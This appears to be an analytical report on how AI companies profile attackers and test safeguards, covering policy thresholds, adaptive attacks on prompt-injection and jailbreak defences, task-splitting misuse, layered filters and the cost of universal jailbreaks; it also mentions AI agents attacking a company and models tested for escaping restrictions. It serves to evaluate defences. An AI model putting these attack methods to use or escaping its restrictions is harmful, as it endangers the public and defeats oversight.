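Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) three times since the version that Zhang read, most recently on 8 July. The lower of its two weapons thresholds still concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon.

In April, the example attacker for the upper threshold, which covers novel weapons, was a "moderately resourced" team with expert backing. It is now a "well-resourced team", which, according to a footnote, could mean a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

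Anthropic (2026) explained its May revision of this threshold in one line of its version log, as a way to "better track the threat model of concern". A similar threshold in the March 2025 version concerned "moderately resourced state programs". Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help such a programme. The July wording is easier to test because it gives a rough budget and a qualification. It isn't clear whether it is also stricter, since the attacker and the kind of help have both changed.

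Anthropic's policy also covers attackers outside Zhang's two categories. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends defences against teams backed by leading states and against malicious employees, including the chief executive. Its table of thresholds still has no row for people who use a model to hack.

OpenAI now has two policies. Zhang quotes the older one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which mentions "novice" actors, experts, terrorists and "professional hackers". On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements. Its middle tier for cyber risk covers models that give "small organizations" substantial help by removing whatever stops them from attacking on a larger scale. OpenAI doesn't say how small these organizations are. In the top tier, the model would plan and carry out the attack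 itself, with a human supplying at most a general goal.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's middle tier concerns a novice with a basic technical background. OpenAI compares the model's help with what that novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Evaluators need this baseline, and most policies leave it out. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the older framework, so these descriptions may change again.

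xAI refers to "bad actors" in its framework of December 2025 without giving their skill, money or time. It is more specific about theft, and claims security sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That phrase excludes governments but doesn't distinguish a bored student from a criminal syndicate.

### RAND's five levels and Zhang's six attributes

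RAND, an American research institute, has a more developed scale in a 2024 report on protecting model weights from thieves. Zhang summarises its five levels of operational capacity:

1. Amateur attempts.
2. Opportunistic efforts by professionals.
3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. Standard operations by institutions with leading cyber capabilities.
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

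RAND describes these levels by headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. At level 2, for example, the attacker is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Google DeepMind's remark about syndicates refers to level 3 of this scale. RAND has a matching scale for defences, which Anthropic uses when it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" against the attackers in its upper weapons threshold.

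A single scale works reasonably well for theft, because groups with more hackers usually also have more money and patience. It works poorly for misuse, because a microbiologist with a grudge may have years of training but no money, and so fit no obvious level. Zhang therefore rates six attributes of the attacker separately. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five, so the table shows only the lowest tier, the highest and one in between.

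| Attribute | Lowest tier | In between | Highest tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Builds software around models | Extends what the field can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Some specific expertise, enough to plan | Mastery and invention |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
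| Infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Restricted facilities that someone else controls | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A week to a month | Over six months |

Magic's profile specifies how much money and time the attacker has and gives some indication of their skill. It omits how many people they work with and what equipment they already have.

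Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. In a study of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme.

The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. Only 272 of 1,360 American terrorism cases had usable dates. About half of those 272 plots took 95 days or less to prepare, and about a quarter took more than 285 days. For hacking, Zhang uses the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone detected them, a median of 14 days in 2025. The two measures are not comparable, because the terrorism figures cover preparation before an attack and the hacking figure covers time after a break-in. Neither dataset covers people who misused AI, and Zhang treats both as rough proxies.

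### Two attackers, two tests

Zhang fills in the attributes for two invented attackers, whom a policy might describe equally well as "moderately capable".

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication with AI | Runs models on their own equipment | Builds software around models |
| Prior domain knowledge | Graduate training in microbiology | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
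| Organisation | Works alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | A shared university laboratory | Purpose-built systems under their own control |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | A day to a week |

Two of these ratings conflict with Zhang's own descriptions. In the text, the researcher has hardly used AI beyond consumer products, which belongs in the lowest tier, and the group rents its infrastructure, so someone else controls it. The researcher's rating matters a lot to a developer, because the developer's filters don't affect someone who can run a model at home. A reader can catch the mistake because the tiers have definitions to check against, which a rating of just "moderately capable" would lack.

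The two profiles need different tests. The researcher already knows the science, so Zhang suggests recruiting participants with a PhD rather than second-year undergraduates, and testing whether the model helps them with planning and logistics. The criminals know less about their targets, so Zhang would test whether the model speeds up research on a target and reduces the expertise that an attack requires. These tests would run over several sessions because the group can divide the work.

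Those tests measure how much a model would help if it agreed to. A developer who wants to know whether the safeguards would stop these people also has to decide how many attempts to allow. Evaluators often report "pass@5" or "pass@100", the share of tasks on which at least one of 5 or 100 attempts succeeds, and Zhang asks which of the two better reflects an attacker's time and money. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

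1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts are independent, a safeguard that fails on 2% of them has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 5 attempts and about an 87% chance in 100. A developer could truthfully publish either figure.

Money hardly limits the number of attempts, even for the researcher. Zhang cites a price of $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) for answers from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, in April 2026. At that price, $1,000 buys about 330,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, not counting the cost of the questions. At ten times the price, it would still buy 33,000. Five attempts are therefore too few to represent either attacker, and 100 probably are too.

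The attackers differ more in how they would make their attempts. Suppose the researcher uses only a chat window and types 20 versions of a request each evening for three months. That is about 1,800 attempts from one account, made slowly enough to look like ordinary use. A fair test would spread handwritten attempts over weeks and check whether the developer's monitoring connects them. The criminals can write a program that makes thousands of attempts in an afternoon from several accounts. The developer then needs to know how many of these attempts succeed before it notices and closes the accounts.

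xAI's rule for releasing a model shows what happens when a policy leaves attempts out. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test. If every question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of an answer each time, an attacker who kept asking would have better than even odds within 14 tries. If the model instead always answered the same few questions and always refused the others, asking again would gain nothing. The 1-in-20 figure is compatible with both cases, and xAI doesn't name an attacker whose persistence would tell a tester how often to repeat each question.

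Attackers can gain from longer attempts as well as more of them. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text, so earlier tests with tight limits had underestimated what an attacker with money could do. OpenAI makes a related allowance in its newer framework by treating the result of a single round of capability testing as a minimum.

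### What the law asks for

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague wording is safer for a company under such a rule. If Magic's $1 million attacker succeeded in a test, Magic would have to explain the failure, whereas a company that had promised only to resist "bad actors" could dispute what that meant.

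The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the way it comes about. xAI's framework quotes the definition, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. One way a model can contribute is by "providing expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon. The definition doesn't specify who receives the help, so it would cover both a novice and a state laboratory. xAI says its framework complies with the law, although the framework contains no profile of the people who might misuse its models.

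The definition is narrower for hacking, where it covers a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This seems to exclude an attack on a hospital that a gang directed with a model's help, however much damage the attack did. OpenAI's newer framework is broader, since it includes the risk that a model makes large attacks easier for malicious people.

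In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the code. In it, OpenAI says that it develops "risk scenarios and threat models" for each kind of risk. The regulator may therefore see attacker profiles that the public doesn't. Outsiders can learn from this statement that OpenAI has threat models, but not whether they are any good.

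### How much a policy can show

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores apply to the 2025 versions and measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether the company carried it out. A company's score therefore doesn't establish how well it tests, or whether it tests at all.

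Companies also have reasons to withhold details. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months that specifies the threats it considered, but it may redact material that someone could use to cause harm. It will acknowledge each redaction and try to justify it briefly. It must get an outside review of the unredacted text only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if the report has significant redactions and covers models capable enough to automate AI research.

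The risk of helping attackers justifies secrecy about some things more than others. A list of the requests that got past a filter would help an attacker directly. An attacker would learn little from a statement that testers played the part of a lone graduate with $1,000 and six months, except perhaps that a larger budget would exceed what the developer had tested. Developers could publish the attacker profile and show the test results to reviewers in private.

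A more serious objection is that a developer who prepares for one kind of attacker may miss another. Anyone who relied on a profile of the 40 European plots would have expected terrorists to spend less than $50,000, and would have underestimated Aum Shinrikyo's spending by a factor of more than a thousand. More recently, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI was seeing more misuse by groups trying to distil its models into rival ones. These groups are not in the risk tiers that OpenAI had published in May.

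The attacker may also be an AI model. After OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began testing its internal defences by having its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these tests. A threat profile that listed only the skills and budgets of human users would not have led anyone to run them.

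Zhang's method partly answers the objection, because a developer can write several profiles or give a range for any attribute. The better reply is that developers don't seem to search more widely when they leave the attacker vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. G42's "even a determined actor" would include Aum Shinrikyo, but no test could show that G42 had met that standard, since there is always someone more determined. If a company instead says it tested against a group with $1 million, an outsider can point to a group that spent $69 million and ask for another test.

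## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

Testers with an attacker profile know whom to imitate, but they can still imitate that person badly. They usually do so by running a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks, often taken from earlier research. A real extortion gang would notice which requests the service refused and change the next one. An adaptive attacker likewise studies the defence and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

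Suppose a developer tests its new filter on 1,000 jailbreaks from a public collection, and the filter stops 990 of them. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 1%. But the engineers who built the filter could read the same collection and may have trained the filter on it, so it may recognise those jailbreaks and few others. An attacker needs only one new jailbreak that works. If they can write it in an afternoon, the filter delays them by an afternoon, and it would delay them no longer if the success rate on the public collection were 0.1%.

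Researchers had already learned this with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of them relied on making the standard attack programs malfunction. Athalye and colleagues modified the programs and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits that each defence's inventors had set for the attacker. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then broke thirteen more defences, even though their inventors had tried to test them adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate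 such attacks, because each one needs careful tailoring to the defence. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warned that research on language models risked repeating this history.

Part of the difficulty is that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none, as Athalye and colleagues point out.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise on twelve defences for language models. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Carlini and Tramèr from the work on image classifiers. Some defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection by a third party.

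Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how the defence is designed, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Depending on the method of attack, the attacker has access to anything from a full copy of the model to only the finished text of its replies. They also gave the attacker a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They say that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in 24 hours. A lone researcher with less than $1,000 might well be unable to pay for that much computing.

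For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. Most of these methods were programs that proposed an attack, observed the result and tried again. The researchers also held an online competition with over 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated graders make mistakes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. The inventors of most of these defences had reported rates near zero. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks was largest for two defences that only alter the text given to the model. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against each, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Competition participants found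 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

The table gives the adaptive results for six of the twelve.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Adaptive success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside material | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96%, against 2% in a static test |
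| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate program to detect injected instructions | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues largely evaluated each one with the test its inventors had used. They also don't measure how often a first attempt works, since the attacker could revise many times. The two figures for MELON show how much a defence can benefit from attackers not knowing how it works, a benefit it would lose once an attacker read the published description.

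Some of the assumptions favoured the attackers. When the programs attacked detectors such as PIGuard, they received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which few services would show to a customer. However, people in the competition also broke every defence they attacked, with only limited feedback. On a subset of the tests, people succeeded in every scenario and the automated search succeeded in 69%. The automated search's result partly overturns the earlier view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, although people were still better at them in 2025. The 100% combines the successes of all 500 participants, so a gang of five might do worse.

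### When the attacker is not the user

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on attacks by a third party. A service can stop a jailbreak by refusing the request, because the person asking is the adversary, but refusing in response to a prompt injection also stops an honest user from getting her emails summarised. The paper therefore measures how often the attacker's task is completed and how often the user's task is completed, both with and without an attack, so a defence that blocks every attack by abandoning the user's task fails.

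The attacker in these experiments can write anything in the web pages or messages that an AI assistant reads, but he can't change the user's request or the model. The adaptive version also watches what the assistant does and rewrites his text in response. This assumption seems reasonable if the assistant is a product that anyone can buy, because the attacker can practise on his own account before he emails a stranger. Without that practice, he would normally learn nothing from a failed attack.

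The study tested seven existing defences on two small models and recorded the success rates of the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each defence. On one model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive attacks, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On the other, the gap was 11.5 points. Some defences that performed very well against static attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

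Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases. The static tests used 420 cases, but the adaptive tests used only 40. Running every attack on all 420 was too expensive, so He and colleagues picked the 40 from the more vulnerable cases. Static attacks would probably have done better on those 40 too.

He and colleagues also propose a defence that trains a model to check whether each action serves the user's request. It kept the success rate of all six of their adaptive attacks below 10%, much better than the older defences did. But the thirteen image defences had also survived their inventors' adaptive tests, so the new defence needs testing by someone who wants to break it.

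Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, use the same term for a different adversary, a user who tries to make a chatbot reveal three passwords in the operator's hidden instructions. They tested nine configurations, one with no defence, against more than 20,000 attacks that a language model wrote and revised. Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter was ordinary software that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions.

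The length of the test mattered a great deal. Most defences looked strong after 25 rounds of ten attacks, and a developer who stopped there would have reported a success. One defence, which placed security rules at both ends of the instructions, had leaked only a trivial fragment by then but leaked nearly everything in round 277. Leaks did not grow steadily, so later ones were hard to predict from the early results.

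The output filter's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the filter searched replies for exact text and the scoring program counted only exact text as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded password could have got past the filter without being counted. They also report 15,000 attacks on the filter, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

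Even if the filter works as well as claimed, it solves an easier problem than the one facing the developer in the hospital example. A password is a known string, so software can search for it. But nobody can list every sentence that would help someone break into a hospital's computers, so a filter against that misuse has to judge meaning, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

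*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker such as the extortion gang gains by asking for help in pieces. The paper's attacker has a weak model without safeguards on his own computer and an account with a strong, well-guarded service. He sends the service harmless-looking questions, and his weak model combines the answers.

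Brown and colleagues measure what the strong service adds by subtracting the share of tasks that the weak model can do alone from the share that the attacker completes with both. This difference measures uplift, which is how much more an adversary achieves with a model than with the other means available. Easy questions can't measure uplift, because the weak model would answer them anyway. The researchers therefore produced 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 about biology that guarded models tended to refuse, weak models usually got wrong, and strong models without such safeguards agreed on.

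OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these multiple-choice questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions up raised it to between 45% and 51%, using at most twelve requests to the service per question. The increase from 1.3% overstates the attacker's gain, because guessing would also beat 1.3%. Making a weapon is also much harder than choosing the right option on 50 questions.

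Splitting a task up did not always beat a jailbreak. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was easier to jailbreak, the two approaches' best results were 66% and 67%. Splitting had a large advantage only on the services that resisted the other attacks. A developer who improves refusals may therefore push attackers towards covert requests, just as the better filter in the hospital example left the criminal with an easier route.

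A detector that read one request at a time could barely tell the pieces from innocent questions. It had an AUC of 0.60, meaning a 60% chance of rating a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.50. After Brown and colleagues trained the detector on the same attack it would face, it scored 0.76.

Judging users instead of individual requests worked better. The system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and showed them together to a larger model, which raised that model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers can still hide by also asking many innocent questions, and the system then either misses them or flags more honest users. They can also spread their requests over several accounts.

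### Layers that miss the same attacks

Developers often respond to evidence like this by saying that they use several safeguards, so if one misses an attack, another may catch it. A second safeguard helps less if it misses many of the same attacks as the first.

Take two invented filters, each of which misses 100 of the same 1,000 attacks, or 10%. If their misses are unrelated, the second filter catches 90 of the 100 that the first one missed, and 10 get past both. If the two filters have the same blind spot, all 100 get past both and the second filter adds nothing. For filters that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same attacks, the combined miss rate is

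*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With 10% for each filter, this comes to 1% + 9% × *ρ*.

| Overlap between the misses | Attacks that get past both filters, out of 1,000 | Combined miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated (*ρ* = 0) | 10 | 1% |
| Partly shared (*ρ* = 0.5) | 55 | 5.5% |
| Identical (*ρ* = 1) | 100 | 10% |

The rate could even fall below 1% if the second filter were especially good at catching what the first one missed, but a developer would have to show that. Multiplying the two miss rates assumes the favourable case in the first row.

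The 1% is also an average over a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive attacker looks for the ones that get past both filters.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested real layers in this way. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests, repeating the experiment three times. Without safeguards, 74% of the attacks succeeded. One safeguard, a second AI model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe, reduced the success rate to 3%. Another reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no detectable difference. All seven together let through 2%, which is too close to 3% to show that the other six added anything.

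Alotaibi and Ahmed then removed the second AI model and attacked the remaining six safeguards together. Multiplying the six separate attack success rates, as if the safeguards failed independently, gives an expected rate of about 14%. They made a more careful prediction of 47% by counting the requests on which all six had failed when attacked one at a time. In the test, 57% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. This improvement was much smaller than either calculation implied. They also tried four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

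The full stack made the model much less useful to honest users. Vicuna-7B alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. It refused 26 with the second AI model added and 83 with all seven safeguards. On another set of harmless requests, the full stack refused 398 of 400. A developer who kept only the second AI model as a safeguard would have had almost the same protection with far fewer of these refusals.

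Much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures arose because Vicuna-7B was more likely to answer some harmful requests than others. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard succeeded on much the same requests, and no pair of safeguards had failures that clearly overlapped more than the successes of those two runs. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the safeguards shared failures because they are similar.

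These are old, small models, so the percentages may not apply to current commercial services. Even the strong layer's 3% depended on the attacker, since a different attack method got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Layers can also help more than they did here. When Deep and colleagues removed the output filter from their full set of defences, the remaining layers leaked small fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks, while the same kinds of defence used singly had eventually leaked nearly everything. A developer can find out how much layering helps only by attacking the assembled system, because tests of the separate layers were poor predictors of how the combination performed.

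### Which adversary to assume

Researchers disagree about whether testers should play the strongest possible attacker or the attackers who actually exist.

Nasr and colleagues want defences tested against the strongest attackers. Security engineers have traditionally assumed a capable, well-informed adversary, since otherwise a defence may look good only because the tester was weak. Attack methods also spread. Athalye and colleagues published working code for all their attacks, so others could use them without the same expertise. Only months after Nasr and colleagues described their search method, He and colleagues used it with Nasr's default settings. Deep and colleagues had a commercial language model write and revise the attacks, which removes much of the skilled labour that tailoring an attack used to require. A method that now requires an expert can later become a tool that others use,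 and a developer whose safeguard must last for years should allow for this when testing it.

Other researchers object that this produces impressive attacks that nobody carries out. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) says that anyone who studies an attack as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker to which it applies. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who included researchers at Meta and Norton, cite abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. Many academic attacks instead calculate gradients to find the most effective change to an input, which usually requires a copy of the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the 2022 paper's observation that there is no concrete evidence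 of any real attacker using gradients to hide a network intrusion.

For chat services, the fullest statement of this view is *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. It asks testers to specify who is attacking, why, and with what access and resources. It argues that a realistic attacker on a hosted service can send only a limited number of requests, because the provider may fix the flaw or ban him, but that testers should assume an attacker who has the model's weights can retrain it. It also recommends giving priority to attacks that develop over a whole conversation. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a talk at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that worst-case methods have crowded out research on such conversations, although real adversaries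 commonly use them.

The evidence about gradients is a weaker argument against Nasr and colleagues than it seems, because they call gradient methods unreliable against language models and had their most consistent success with people writing prompts by hand, which real attackers also do. Evidence about past attacks also reflects past defences. A criminal has no reason to try anything sophisticated while a simple trick works, and may change methods once a better filter stops it.

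The realists are right that an attacker's budget matters, though, since an attack that needs 5,000 attempts is useless to someone who loses his account after 200. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure the resources an attack requires, and they accept that detectors are useful in practice for stopping some unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. Success rates alone are also not enough to judge a safeguard. Wang and colleagues point out that a tester can report a 100% failure rate by stopping after one successful jailbreak, or 1% for the same model by adding 99 unsuccessful ones.

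Much of the dispute goes away if test designers decide separately whether attackers can adapt and how large their budget is. The extortion gang will revise its requests but has only a few hundred dollars and a month, so a test with fixed attacks or unlimited computing doesn't represent it. A fair test would tell the testers how the filter works, give them ordinary subscriptions and let them revise their attacks for a month. It would record how many attempts they made before they succeeded or the developer stopped them.

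A developer can use each kind of test for a different decision:

- A static test can tell it whether to release an update, because the test shows whether attacks that it had already fixed have started working again.
- An adaptive test with a realistic budget can tell it whether a service meets a requirement that names an actor, whether a safeguard prevents enough misuse to justify the harmless requests it blocks, and how quickly staff must respond to a new jailbreak.
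- A worst-case test can tell it whether to rely on a safeguard when one success would be disastrous or the decision is hard to reverse. It might be deciding, for example, whether an assistant that reads strangers' emails should also be able to move its user's money.

If Spotlighting were the only protection against those emails for an assistant with access to the user's bank account, the worst-case result of more than 95% would be reason enough to remove that access. Spotlighting could still be worth keeping in an assistant that only summarises emails, because it might stop people who copy old attacks from the internet.

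## Outside tests of commercial AI services

Researchers could install the defences in those experiments on their own machines and inspect them. A company that sells a chat service usually keeps its filters private and may change them at any time. Outsiders can still attack the finished service and record how many hours, how much money or how many attempts it takes to break it.

Developers publish refusal rates more often than estimates of the time and money an attack would take. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreak tests, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Both figures depend on which jailbreaks OpenAI put in the set. An evaluator can't tell from either figure whether an attacker would need an hour or a year to find a jailbreak that works. Estimates of time and money can be compared directly with the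 attacker's resources in a threat profile, but a percentage can't.

Choosing a service by its refusal rate on single requests can also rule out the one that best resists persistent attackers. The network company Cisco tested 15 closed models, first with single requests and then with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models did best on single requests, letting through only a few percent, but let through 11% to 16% of the persistent attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single requests but the lowest of all against persistent attackers, about 8%.

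Most outside tests that measure cost look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information. Someone planning an attack needs many answers, so a jailbreak that worked once by luck would be of little use. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", which makes results hard to compare.

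### FAR.AI's price for breaking a service

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the cost in dollars in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, attacked xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. The test had four steps:

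1. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million different attacks.
2. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.
3. The team tried every attack on eight harmful requests in each area. An attack stayed in the running for a given service and area if it worked on at least half of them.
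4. The survivors had to work on at least half of 24 new requests and then faced the full set of 72 for that area. An attack that succeeded on over 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Service | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average spending per jailbreak in the random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
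| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Experience made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any particular service, so tailored attacks would probably do better.

The $58 is an average over 63 jailbreaks, which implies that the team spent about $3,700 on Grok in all. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it, but many of the 63 were variations on the same idea, so they don't represent 63 separate chances of success. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and pays for a full test only if it looks promising:

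cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | None found | None found |

These figures are more useful for judging a requirement. The untrained person with $500 in the hospital example could afford the estimated price for Grok but not quite the one for Gemini. However, he doesn't have FAR.AI's toolkit, and the estimates leave out the cost of building it, the attacker's time and any accounts he loses. The estimates are also based on what each company charges per request, so a cheap service looks less secure than an expensive one that takes the same number of attempts to break.

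FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical results don't support this for biology if the attack has to pass the 75% threshold, because neither the random search nor the expert found a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's attacks had worked on the previous version, Grok 4.3, so xAI seems to have improved its biology safeguards specifically. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

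### What the test leaves out

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attackers because searching against a live service is expensive. The attacks that include a follow-up message send the same one regardless of the service's reply. The test also covers only conversations. A model working as an agent, with tools to run programs or browse the web, might do harmful things that it would refuse to describe, or refuse to do harmful things that it would describe.

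The ranking doesn't measure how services treat honest users, so a service that refused every request would rank first. Scale AI's *Fortress*, an older type of benchmark with a fixed set of just over 1,000 harmful prompts, is better in this respect because it pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports how often a model refuses each kind.

An AI model graded the answers in FAR.AI's test. To check the grader, the researchers read 600 answers and found 246 real successes. The grader had missed 58 of them, or 23.6%, but had wrongly counted only 8 failures as successes. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so the same jailbreak would average 67% and fall below the threshold.

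This could explain why the search found no universal biological jailbreaks, but it can't be the whole explanation. The grader also missed 27% in explosives, which should have kept every jailbreak there below the threshold, yet the search found several. The grader probably misses fewer of the full, clear answers that the best jailbreaks produce. The biological figure also comes from only 60 successes. Still, a result of "none found" from this test is least reliable in biology.

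Grader error is a less likely explanation for the two strongest services' scores of zero. The researchers read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, older models from the same companies, and found no real successes that the grader could have missed.

### Why "none found" gives only a lower bound

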